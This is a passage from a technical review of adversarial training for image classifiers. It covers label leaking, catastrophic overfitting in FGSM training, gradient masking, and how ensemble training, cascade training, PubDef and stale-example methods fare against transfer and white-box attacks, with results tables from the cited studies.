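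One-step examples computed on the trained network were also weak against other networks. They left the ordinary Inception v3 with 63.6% accuracy, while examples from Inception v4 reduced it to 56.2%. If training had only taught the network to resist strong examples, its gradients should still have produced examples that worked on other networks. The trained network did gain some real robustness, scoring 7.5 points higher than the ordinary one on the examples from Inception v4, but this is far less than the 43 points it gained in the white-box one-step test.

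### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained and tested a model with standard FGSM, which uses the true label. At ε = 16/255, the model was more accurate on attacked images (87.0%) than on clean ones (76.6%).

A network trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the correct label from the changes the attack makes, an effect called label leaking. This can happen because FGSM computes each change from the correct label in a simple, predictable way. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the network classifies an altered image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not.

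The effect disappeared when they used the least likely class instead of the true label, which gave 72.0% accuracy on attacked images and 77.3% on clean ones. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their changes are more varied. They rechecked the 2014 MNIST network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack caused so many errors on that network that nobody had noticed the leaked labels. They advise against measuring robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label.

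Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The networks overfitted to the FGSM examples, which the paper attributes to label leaking. They performed poorly on clean images and showed no robustness to PGD. With smaller ε, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD found similar examples, so FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against.

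This result limits what a transfer test can show. Papernot and colleagues had also trained MNIST networks on fresh FGSM examples. A network trained at ε = 0.15 and attacked at 0.3 kept 89.9% accuracy on FGSM examples made with its own gradients, but only 61.5% on examples made with a surrogate. A network trained at 0.3 scored 99.1% and 98.7% in the same two tests (all converted from attack success rates). They concluded that training against small changes had masked the gradients, while training against larger ones had not and had stopped their transfer attack. But both tests used FGSM, and given what Mądry and colleagues found at the same budget, high and nearly equal scores on them do not rule out a collapse under PGD.

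### Catastrophic overfitting

The failure often arrives suddenly, partway through training. *Fast is better than free* named it "catastrophic overfitting" and showed how strongly it depends on the details of the one-step attack. These are the results on CIFAR-10, tested at 8/255 with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| FGSM used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
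| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy gives no warning, since the two networks with no robustness have some of the highest scores in that column.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked the collapse during training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the one-step attack had been nearly as strong as PGD, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

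They traced the change to the shape of the loss around each image, which they measured with a quantity called gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random change within the budget. If the loss is linear over the whole range, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst permitted change. In the one-dimensional example above, the slope at a random point has the same sign as the slope at the original input 7 times in 12 and the opposite sign 5 times in 12, so the alignment is 1/6. In the CIFAR-10 network, alignment fell sharply during the collapse. The same can happen in a network with only one convolutional layer and a few filters.

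#### Why a random start helps

*Fast is better than free* suggested that a random start helps because it exposes the network to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every pixel to move by exactly plus or minus ε, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not the reason a random start helps.

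They argue instead that a random start makes the average change to the input smaller. After clipping to the budget, a random start with a step of 10/255 changes the input about as much as plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. The loss is closer to a straight line over shorter distances, so the one-step attack stays accurate. Plain FGSM with a 7/255 step and early stopping reached 45.35%, close to the 45.60% with a random start, while a step of 8/255 gave 36.35%.

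*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives another reason: a random start lets a network recover after a collapse. To test this, the experimenters removed the random start and ran PGD training for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, whereas training with a random start alone collapsed for good after about 15,000 batches. Both explanations may be right, since shorter steps could make collapses rarer and random starts could make them reversible.

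A random start only partly solves the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest perturbation budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse in robust accuracy from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

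#### Later cures

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. N-FGSM, from 2022, is simpler. Teymourian and colleagues describe it as using stronger random noise at the start and not clipping the result back to within ε. Its changes to training examples can therefore exceed ε, which makes its success hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start works only by making changes smaller.

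The *FastAT Benchmark* compares these methods on the same network, with three runs each. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM reached 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack after 32 minutes of training, GradAlign reached 47.99% after 94 minutes, and multi-step PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% after 117 minutes. The standard deviation between runs was 0.41 points for N-FGSM and 5.33 points for FGSM with an ordinary random start, which averaged 43.09%. Plain FGSM scored 37.28% instead of zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which has much the same effect as stopping early.

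That safeguard can fail. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 50.74% accuracy under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Given these figures for three runs, at least one run must have scored about 5% or lower under AutoAttack, while every run must have scored at least 45% under ten-step PGD. The masking in that low-scoring run was strong enough to make iterative attacks overestimate robustness, including the attack used to choose the checkpoint.

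LIET, published in 2025, tries to prevent the collapse by removing label information during training. It reached 49.99% on CIFAR-10 and had the best AutoAttack scores of the benchmark's fast methods on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Its success suggests that label leaking, or something close to it, contributes to catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) makes a related argument, treating the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, much as a network with a planted backdoor responds to a particular pattern in its input. This would explain how accuracy under FGSM can double while all other robustness disappears.

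#### What happens to the weights

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights rather than the attack. Pan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved both the current weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Within one 100-batch interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout.

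Pan then tested weights along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the model lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy. Robust and fragile weights thus had nearly the same training loss, which is close to a direct observation of what Tramèr and colleagues had described. This also explains why training does not restore the lost robustness, since the loss hardly changes along this line and its gradient barely pushes the weights back towards the robust ones.

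Clean accuracy rises because, once FGSM produces only harmless changes, the network is in effect training on clean images. Weak iterative attacks also fail to reveal the problem. After the collapse, the network had 86% accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD broke it.

To counter collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. Combined with a training loss that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close, the resets gave an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as multi-step PGD training. None of the four runs collapsed, whereas two of four did without the resets. This is weak evidence, because by Pan's calculation four successes are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The resets do not fix plain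 FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts as well. One collapsed run kept a high PGD score on the held-out images, so a rule based on that score would not have detected the collapse.

### Why the examples must depend on the model

The degenerate minimum exists only because the adversarial example x_FGSM(θ) depends on the model's parameters θ. When the examples are fixed, training can lower the loss on one of them only by making the model classify it better. The objective does not include the gradient of the loss at the original input, so making that gradient misleading does not reduce the training loss.

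Tramèr and colleagues based ensemble adversarial training on this point, and they measured less gradient masking when some of the examples came from models that were already trained. A model trained entirely on a fixed set of examples could still have uninformative gradients, but the cause would be something other than the examples, such as distillation or a component with a flat output.

PGD training can in principle have the same problem, because PGD examples also depend on the current weights, and the training loss can be low whenever the attack misses the worst change. But the loss surface would have to misdirect many successive steps from a random starting point, which is harder than misdirecting a single step from the original image.

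Label leaking is different because it needs only a predictable relation between the label and the change to the input. A stored set of FGSM examples computed with the true labels could contain such a relation, and a model could score well on the set by learning to infer the labels from that relation. This would be a coverage gap rather than gradient masking, because an attacker could still use the model's own gradients to find its adversarial examples.

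## Controlled experiments: models trained on surrogate examples, then attacked through their own gradients

A model in training cannot weaken adversarial examples that come from other models, but training on them may still leave it vulnerable to attacks that use its own gradients. This vulnerability can be measured in three defences published between 2017 and 2023, because researchers tested each one with both transfer and white-box attacks. Ensemble adversarial training and cascade training used adversarial examples from both other models and the model in training, while PubDef used only examples from other models.

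### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues used their method to train two Inception v3 networks and one Inception ResNet v2 network on ImageNet. They replaced half of the images in each batch with one-step adversarial examples computed on a randomly chosen network. For the first Inception v3 network, the choice was between the network itself and two pretrained ones, so about two-thirds of its adversarial examples, or one-third of all its training images, did not depend on its weights. For the second, they used three pretrained networks, which raised these shares to three-quarters and three-eighths. For the Inception ResNet v2 network, they used two pretrained networks.

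A defender can compute the finished networks' gradients in advance, but Tramèr and colleagues kept all the networks in memory. This limited them to batches of 16 images, half the size Kurakin and colleagues had used. Training an Inception v3 network took 280 epochs instead of 187, which Tramèr and colleagues attributed to the smaller batches and the harder examples.

They then computed five kinds of attack at ε = 16/256 on three networks not used in training, and on all three combined. The last column below gives each listed network's accuracy under the worst of these 20 transfer attacks. All figures are converted from error rates.

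| Network | Adversarial examples from its own weights | Clean accuracy | One step, own gradients | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | No adversarial training | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3 | All | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-third | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3 | One-quarter | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | No adversarial training | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
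| Inception ResNet v2 | All | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-third | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Training on examples from other networks clearly helped against transfer attacks. The Inception ResNet kept 73.0% accuracy under the worst of them, only 6.8 points below its clean accuracy. But the strongest transfer attacks in the test were one-step attacks, the kind the networks had trained on, so the test covered new surrogates better than new attack methods. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) later reported a transfer attack that used a surrogate trained on multi-step examples and cut Inception v3's accuracy under the worst transfer attack from 66.6% to 47.1%.

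#### Less masking

The last two columns for Inception v3 also show gradient masking decreasing. The network trained only on its own examples kept 73.4% accuracy under the white-box one-step attack but 59.2% under the strongest transfer attack, although white-box attacks normally lower accuracy more. Adding examples from two finished networks narrowed the gap to four points, and with three the normal order returned. This comparison slightly exaggerates the masking because it compares one white-box attack with the strongest of 20 transfer attacks.

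Tramèr and colleagues also measured gradient masking directly, as the share of the highest known loss that a one-step attack reached. On Inception v3, this share was 19% without adversarial training and fell to 7% after training only on the network's own adversarial examples. It recovered to 13% and 18% in the two ensemble-trained networks, and was higher in the one that saw fewer of its own examples. On Inception ResNet, the share was 17% without adversarial training, 8% after training on the network's own examples, and 14% after ensemble training. After ensemble training, two gradient steps were also a better attack than a random step followed by a gradient step, so the gradient at the original image was useful again.

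This fits their explanation of masking. Misleading gradients lower the training loss only on batches of adversarial examples made using the network's own weights, and those were now a third or a quarter of the batches instead of all.

The drop from 73.4% to 56.7% in the white-box one-step column therefore has two possible causes. One, which Tramèr and colleagues point out, is that the network had trained on fewer examples of this kind. The other is that the attack had become stronger because it started from a less misleading gradient. If so, part of the drop comes from measuring robustness more accurately.

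Results on MNIST were less consistent. Tramèr and colleagues tested four network designs at ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one design, adding three finished networks raised accuracy under the worst transfer attack from 70.7% to 85.5%. For another, adding one finished network lowered it from 67.5% to 61.4%, and adding three raised it only to 70.2% (all converted from error rates). A third design gained almost nothing from three finished networks. It had already shown little masking, apparently because it randomly dropped some input pixels during training.

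#### No white-box robustness

None of this made the ImageNet networks robust to a white-box attacker. Tramèr and colleagues state that iterative attacks, and one-step attacks with a random start, still succeeded about as often as on the network trained only on its own examples. They left out the figures. Kannan and colleagues supply them for attacks of up to ten steps and budgets of up to 16/255:

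| Training on ImageNet | Accuracy under the worst white-box attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% |
| One-step examples from the network itself | 1.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% |
| Clean images and fresh PGD examples | 3.9% |

These were targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong answer. An attack that accepted any wrong answer would have been easier, so the 1.3% figure overstates the model's robustness.

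Ensemble training thus removed much of the gradient masking but did not change white-box accuracy. The model remained vulnerable mostly because its training examples did not cover the adversarial examples that an iterative attacker could find using the improved gradients. Neither the already trained networks nor the one-step attack had supplied these during training.

The last row of the table shows that fresh PGD training reached only 3.9%, even though it took Kannan and colleagues about six days on 53 graphics processors. Nearly every method available at the time failed on ImageNet at this perturbation budget, so the experiment cannot show how much robustness ensemble training lost by using other networks' examples. CIFAR-10 allows a better comparison because fresh training works there.

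### Cascade training

Ensemble training used one-step examples from undefended networks. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, argued for training on iterative examples from an adversarially trained network. They had noticed that iterative examples transferred well only between networks trained in the same way. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 16/255, iterative examples from one undefended network reduced another's accuracy to 2.7%, while examples from one adversarially trained network reduced another's to 28.5%. When only one of the two networks was adversarially trained, the target's accuracy stayed between 55% and 61%.

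They also started the new network from the same initial weights as the surrogate, because this makes the two networks' adversarial examples more alike. Their surrogate was therefore about as close to the target as a separately trained network can be, so this is the setting where a stored set of examples is most likely to be able to replace the target's own gradients. Later evidence on choosing surrogates is mixed. *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarially trained surrogates tend to give more transferable examples, but *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent relation between a surrogate's own robustness and how well its examples transferred among 68 defended CIFAR-10 models.

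Each batch of 128 images contained 64 adversarial ones. Some were iterative examples computed on the finished surrogate, with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, and the rest were one-step examples computed on the network in training. Na and colleagues do not give the exact split, but the surrogate examples made up less than half of all training images. In some runs they also added a penalty for differences between the network's internal representations of an altered image and its original.

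The next table compares six versions of a 110-layer network. The fourth column is based on an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. It gives the number of images, out of 100, on which the attack needed a change larger than 4/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of seven iterative transfer attacks.

| Source of adversarial examples | FGSM, own gradients, 16/255 | Iterative, own gradients, 4/255 | Carlini–Wagner, 4/255 | Worst transfer attack, 16/255 |
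|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own one-step only | 95.2% | 9.2% | 4 of 100 | 27.9% |
| Own, plus one-step from undefended networks | 72.9% | 21.1% | 6 of 100 | 54.7% |
| Own, plus iterative from a defended network | 66.7% | 33.4% | 5 of 100 | 56.4% |
| Own one-step only, with penalty | 91.6% | 20.9% | 7 of 100 | 39.6% |
| Own, plus one-step from undefended networks, with penalty | 54.5% | 38.3% | 16 of 100 | 67.7% |
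| Own, plus iterative from a defended network, with penalty | 69.1% | 42.5% | 15 of 100 | 63.9% |

Clean accuracy was between 91.3% and 92.3% in every case. The first and third rows come closest to a controlled experiment, since the networks share a design and initial weights and differ mainly in where some of the adversarial examples came from. Adding the stored examples raised accuracy under the iterative attack from 9.2% to 33.4% but made no visible difference against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The iterative attack took only five steps of 1/255 each and was the same attack that had produced the stored examples. The network had learned to resist that attack far better than white-box attacks in general.

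Masking also decreased here. The first network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 86.0% at 2/255 to 95.2% at 16/255, although a larger budget cannot weaken an attack that uses it well. In the last network, trained with stored examples and the penalty, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 69.1% as the budget grew. The five-step attack left 42.5% accuracy at 4/255, while the Carlini–Wagner attack left about 15%, so some masking may remain, or five steps may be too few.

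The last column shows how much a transfer test can overstate robustness. The full cascade network kept 63.9% accuracy under the worst transfer attack at 16/255, but a white-box attack at only 4/255 reduced its accuracy to about 15%. The version without the penalty had its lowest transfer accuracy, 56.4%, against examples from an undefended network, the only kind of surrogate that had not supplied any of its stored examples.

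#### The comparison with fresh training

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-examined cascade training and listed its accuracy as 15% at ε = 0.015, or about 4/255. A network trained on fresh PGD examples, using the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept over 70% at the same budget. The re-evaluation could not reduce cascade training's accuracy below what Na and colleagues had claimed, because they had already used a strong attack, but it did show how low that accuracy was.

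With only 100 test images, 15 successes are compatible with a true accuracy of about 9% to 23%, but that uncertainty is small next to a gap of 55 points. A more serious problem is that the two networks differed in more than the source of their examples. They had different designs, and the examples computed on the cascade network's own weights were made in one step, which is a weak form of training in any case. These differences probably explain some of the gap, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the examples' source.

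### PubDef

*PubDef* removes this complication because none of its adversarial examples depend on the weights of the model being trained. Sitawarin and colleagues designed it to defend against an attacker who downloads a public model for the same task, runs a known attack on it and submits the result to the target. The attacker cannot see the target's weights, train a new surrogate or send the target a long series of queries. The defender is supposed to block those routes by other means, such as keeping the weights secret and detecting repeated queries.

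#### The game

With *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms, such an attacker has only *s·a* combinations to choose from, and each produces a single altered copy of a given image. *PubDef* treats the choice as a game in which the attacker picks a combination, the defender picks a model, and the defender's payoff is the model's accuracy on the resulting images.

In a simple version of the game, the attacker runs PGD on one of four public models. The defender trains four models in advance, one against each of these attacks, and uses one of them at random. Each does well against the attack it was trained on and less well against the others. If both sides choose their probabilities optimally, the defender's average accuracy is 73.0%.

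The defender can do better by training one model against all the attacks:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{s\cdot a} \pi_i\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv},i}, y)\Big]$$

Here x_adv,i is the copy of image x produced by the i-th combination, and πᵢ is the weight the defender gives it. The formula resembles the usual adversarial training objective, except that x_adv,i does not depend on θ. There is no known efficient way to solve this version exactly, because each choice of weights leads to a different trained model, so the players no longer have a fixed table of payoffs. In practice, picking one combination at random for each training step worked about as well as anything else. With equal weights on the four attacks, a single model scored 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against them.

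Here the attacker must choose from a list, whereas in the game of Meunier and colleagues, described earlier, the attacker could choose any permitted change. Even a perfect solution would therefore not guarantee robustness against an attacker who can compute a change that is not on the list.

#### Results against transfer attacks

The full experiments used 24 public models for each dataset, half of them ordinary and half robust in some way, and 11 attack algorithms. That gives 264 transfer attacks. For CIFAR-10, *PubDef* trained on only four of them, PGD on four surrogates, and on the other two datasets it trained on three. Accuracy under the worst of the 264 was as follows:

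| Dataset | Clean: PubDef | Clean: fresh training | Worst transfer attack: PubDef | Worst transfer attack: fresh training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 85.3% | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 68.8% | 50.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

The models with fresh training were the most robust models of the same architecture on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, and these figures probably use the same budget. "Worst" means the single combination with the lowest average accuracy. An attacker who tried several combinations on each image would do at least as well.

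Sitawarin and colleagues were surprised by how well training on a few attacks worked against the others. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy was 90.3% across the four training attacks and 88.6% across all 264. The drop was similar on CIFAR-100 and larger on ImageNet, from 70.6% to 63.0%.

The choice of surrogates strongly affected accuracy under attack. The researchers took one surrogate from each of four groups of public models: ordinary models, models adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, models adversarially trained with a limit on the total change to the image, and models trained to handle corruptions such as blur and noise. Leaving out the surrogate trained with a limit on total change lowered accuracy under the worst attack from 88.6% to 60.1%, and leaving out the one trained to handle corruptions lowered it to 56.9%. In each such test, the most damaging attack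 came from the group they had left out. Adding more surrogates from the same groups, up to all 24, raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

When they drew the four surrogates without ensuring that every group was present, average accuracy under the worst attack was 62.9%, lower than with fresh training. The defence therefore relies on knowing roughly which surrogates attackers will use. They also tested their first choice of surrogates against attacks from all the public models, and replaced one surrogate on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as a result. On those two datasets, the models left out of training had therefore still influenced it.

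#### Why it generalises, and to what

*PubDef* offers an explanation for this success that also suggests its limits: attacks computed on similar surrogates push an image in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between two attacks' changes to an image was 0.23 among surrogates trained with a per-pixel limit and 0.24 among those trained with a limit on total change, compared with 0.04 among ordinary surrogates. In three images the paper examines, about 15 dimensions captured 90% of the variation within each of the first two groups.

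A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker can change it in 3,072 independent directions. The 264 stored changes to one image span at most 264 of those directions, and far fewer if they cluster. A model can learn to resist changes in those directions without becoming robust in the others. This would also explain how PubDef keeps clean accuracy within 0.2 points of an undefended model on CIFAR-10, while fresh training loses 11 points. A PubDef model can keep using fragile features as long as the stored attacks leave them intact, like the model in the earlier three-feature example that relied on x₂.

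#### White-box attacks and queries

*PubDef* reports in a single sentence that white-box PGD with enough steps reduces accuracy to 0%. The authors expected this and recommend the defence only where the weights can be kept secret.

An attacker who can query the model also does well. The Square attack uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the correct answer.

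| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | Worst transfer attack | Square, 100 queries | Square, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Fresh training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% |

PubDef looks almost 20 points more robust than fresh training under transfer attacks, but it is 58.5 points less robust when the attacker can make 1,000 queries. Attackers who see only the predicted label also fool it more easily. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, one such attack with 1,000 queries needed an average change of 0.047 per pixel to fool PubDef, compared with 0.154 for the model with fresh training and 0.028 for the undefended model. Sitawarin and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the inputs makes PubDef as robust as fresh training under the Square attack, but the noise provides this protection without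 fixing the model's weakness.

Ordinary PGD finds an adversarial example for every test image by following PubDef's own gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain PubDef's high scores against transfer attacks. The Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, also finds many adversarial examples. PubDef is therefore vulnerable to changes that its training didn't cover. The transfer tests missed this weakness only because, for most images, none of the 264 stored changes fooled the model.

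Training on fixed data can still mask a model's gradients. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) tried to build training sets that make a model robust through ordinary training, without using attacks at any point. Models trained on these sets resisted PGD but failed under AutoAttack, a sign of masked gradients. The same happened with an older set of this kind, which other researchers had built using adversarially trained networks. Those images replaced the original training images entirely, so the case differs from PubDef's. But it shows that changing the data alone can mask gradients, so a white-box attack is needed to check for masking.

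#### Cost

Storing the examples made training considerably cheaper. *PubDef* measures cost in units of T, the time for one epoch of fresh adversarial training with ten-step PGD. Computing four versions of each training image on each of four surrogates costs 16T, and each epoch afterwards costs about 0.2T. Over N epochs the total is

$$16T + 0.2NT \quad\text{compared with}\quad NT$$

For 50 epochs this is 26T compared with 50T, and for 200 epochs, the length of PubDef's own CIFAR-10 training, it is 56T compared with 200T. A defender who trains several models can reuse the stored examples, so the 16T is needed only once. Using one version of each image per surrogate instead of four would reduce the 16T to 4T, and it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only half a point. These savings apply to a defence against transfer attacks, which does not provide what fresh training does.

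### The three methods compared

The table below uses the second Inception v3 network for ensemble training and the version with the penalty for cascade training. Datasets and budgets differ between columns, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| | Ensemble training | Cascade training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Surrogates | Three undefended networks | One defended network | Four public models, three of them robust in some way |
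| Adversarial examples independent of the model | Three-quarters | Some, split not stated | All |
| Clean accuracy | 75.8% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Worst transfer attack | 66.6% (16/256) | 63.9% (16/255) | 88.6% |
| White-box attack | 1.3% (up to 16/255) | About 15% (4/255) | 0% |
| Fresh PGD training under white-box attack | 3.9% (up to 16/255) | Over 70% (about 4/255) | Not compared |
| Signs of masking | Reduced | Reduced, some may remain | None, since PGD succeeds |

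Each method did well against transfer attacks but lost most or all of that accuracy when the attacker used the model's own gradients. PubDef provides the strongest evidence against stored examples, because nothing else in its training could have caused the loss. The evidence is weakest for ensemble training, since training on fresh examples did little better at that budget.

### A recent study of deepfake detectors

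Researchers still train on stored examples and do not always attack the finished model. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors on clean images to classify faces as real or manipulated, then computed adversarial examples on each at 9/255. They then trained new detectors from scratch on 80% clean images and 20% stored adversarial ones. The stored examples came from the earlier detector of the same design in some runs and from several designs in others, so they never depended on the new detector's weights.

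The study reports attack success rates, so the accuracies given here are 100% minus those rates. In what it calls the white-box case, the original detectors averaged 14.3% accuracy on images attacked with three methods: FGSM, a four-step PGD, and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequency patterns. Detectors trained on stored examples of all three attacks averaged 98.9%.

However, the test examples also came from the original detectors. "White-box" here means that the attacker and defender use the same design and training data. No attack used the new detectors' gradients. The 98.9% is therefore accuracy on a fixed set of examples made with the same surrogates and attacks as the training examples.

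Even in this limited test, adversarial training left gaps. Detectors trained only on stored FGSM examples averaged 99.6% on new FGSM examples made with the original detectors, but 49.4% on PGD examples made with those same detectors. Serrano and colleagues also tested the detectors trained on all three attacks on a second collection of videos, where their accuracy on attacked images was 40.9%, lower than the 47.0% of detectors with no adversarial training. The researchers suggest that the detectors had overfitted to patterns in their stored examples. Running PGD on the new detectors themselves would show how much of the 98.9% remains when an attacker has the weights.

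## Controlled experiments: how out of date the training examples may be

A defender who lacks the compute to run a full attack at every training step can do better than with a stored set of examples by reusing perturbations made slightly earlier on the same model. Whether this works depends on how much the weights have changed since then and whether the defender keeps updating the perturbations.

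### A fixed delay on MNIST

Bhat, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of training on out-of-date adversarial examples. They wanted several graphics processors to compute examples while another trained on them, which meant that examples would arrive after the weights had changed. To control this delay, they simulated it on one processor. Each new batch of PGD examples joined the back of a queue, and the network trained on the batch at the front. With a queue of length s, every example was s training steps old.

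The experiments varied s from 1 to 1,024 in powers of two, on MNIST with ε = 0.3 (pixel values from 0 to 1). For s up to 32, the finished network kept about 90% accuracy under PGD on its own weights. For larger s, accuracy fell to about 5%. With 128 images per batch and 55,000 training images, a delay of 64 steps is only about 15% of an epoch.

At s = 64, the network did well on the delayed training examples and badly on fresh ones. PGD on the current weights found the failures, so this was a coverage gap. When training used fresh examples, the changes were scattered over many pixels, but with the delay they formed a line segment that moved across the image and back. Bhat and colleagues compare this to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the other's moves several turns late.

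The earlier example with three features shows how a delay can cause such a cycle. If the model's weight w on x₂ is positive, the attacker changes that feature to −0.1y, and if w is negative, to 1.1y. Suppose that each training step adds c times the attacked value to w, counted in favour of the correct label. Then w falls by 0.1c per step while the examples come from a positive weight, and rises by 1.1c while they come from a negative one. With fresh examples, w turns back as soon as it crosses zero. With examples s steps old, it keeps going for another s steps, so it swings between about

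$$-0.1\,c\,s \quad\text{and}\quad 1.1\,c\,s$$

For c = 0.01 and s = 64, w reaches about 0.7, although its robust value is zero. The swing in w grows with both the delay and the size of the training steps, so there is no reason to expect a limit of 32 steps on other datasets or at other learning rates.

When Bhat and colleagues trained the s = 64 network for 300,000 steps instead of 60,000, however, its accuracy on fresh examples suddenly rose about halfway through and then stayed close to its accuracy on delayed ones. They have no firm explanation for this. In their working system with eight processors, the trainer shared its weights only every 100 steps, so some examples were probably more than 64 steps old. That network still reached about 90% robust accuracy, and training took nine minutes instead of four hours. A mixture of newer and older examples may be safer than a constant delay,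 but they did not test this.

### Earlier versions of the same model

Training on fresh examples can still fail for the other reason, gradient masking, if the attack that makes them is weak. Bhat and colleagues trained one MNIST network on fresh four-step PGD examples. Its accuracy was 99.98% against that attack run on its own weights, but 54.18% against examples made by running the same attack on a network trained with eight steps. The eight-step network did no worse on transferred examples than on those made with its own weights.

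If a model's current gradients have become misleading, its older ones may still be useful for attacking it. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, saved a network after every epoch of FGSM training and attacked the finished network with FGSM examples made from each saved version. The most damaging examples came from versions saved early in training. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255, the most damaging set of examples reduced the finished network's accuracy to 56.09%.

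The method adds FGSM examples made with earlier copies of the model to training. It saves a copy each time the training loss drops by another 0.2, and stops saving once the loss is below 0.5. Each batch contains clean images, FGSM examples from the current model and FGSM examples from one saved copy. The method switches to a different saved copy every quarter of an epoch. Unlike ensemble adversarial training, it gives a defender varied surrogates without training extra models.

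In the same test, the worst checkpoint left this gray-box model with 79.28% accuracy. Models trained with ensemble adversarial training scored between 53.96% and 56.11%, though they used ResNet-34 instead of ResNet-18.

These figures probably overstate robustness by a lot. Every attack is FGSM, and the test examples come from checkpoints of the same training run that supplied the training examples. A score of 79.28% is suspiciously high. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, a larger network trained on fresh ten-step PGD examples had only 63.5% accuracy under FGSM at almost the same budget. On CIFAR-100, the gray-box model's worst-case accuracy rose from 65.43% to 67.41% when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, which is another sign of a weak test. Vivek and colleagues report no white-box PGD result, so their experiment cannot rule out either masking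 or a coverage gap.

### Why the recent past is a good surrogate

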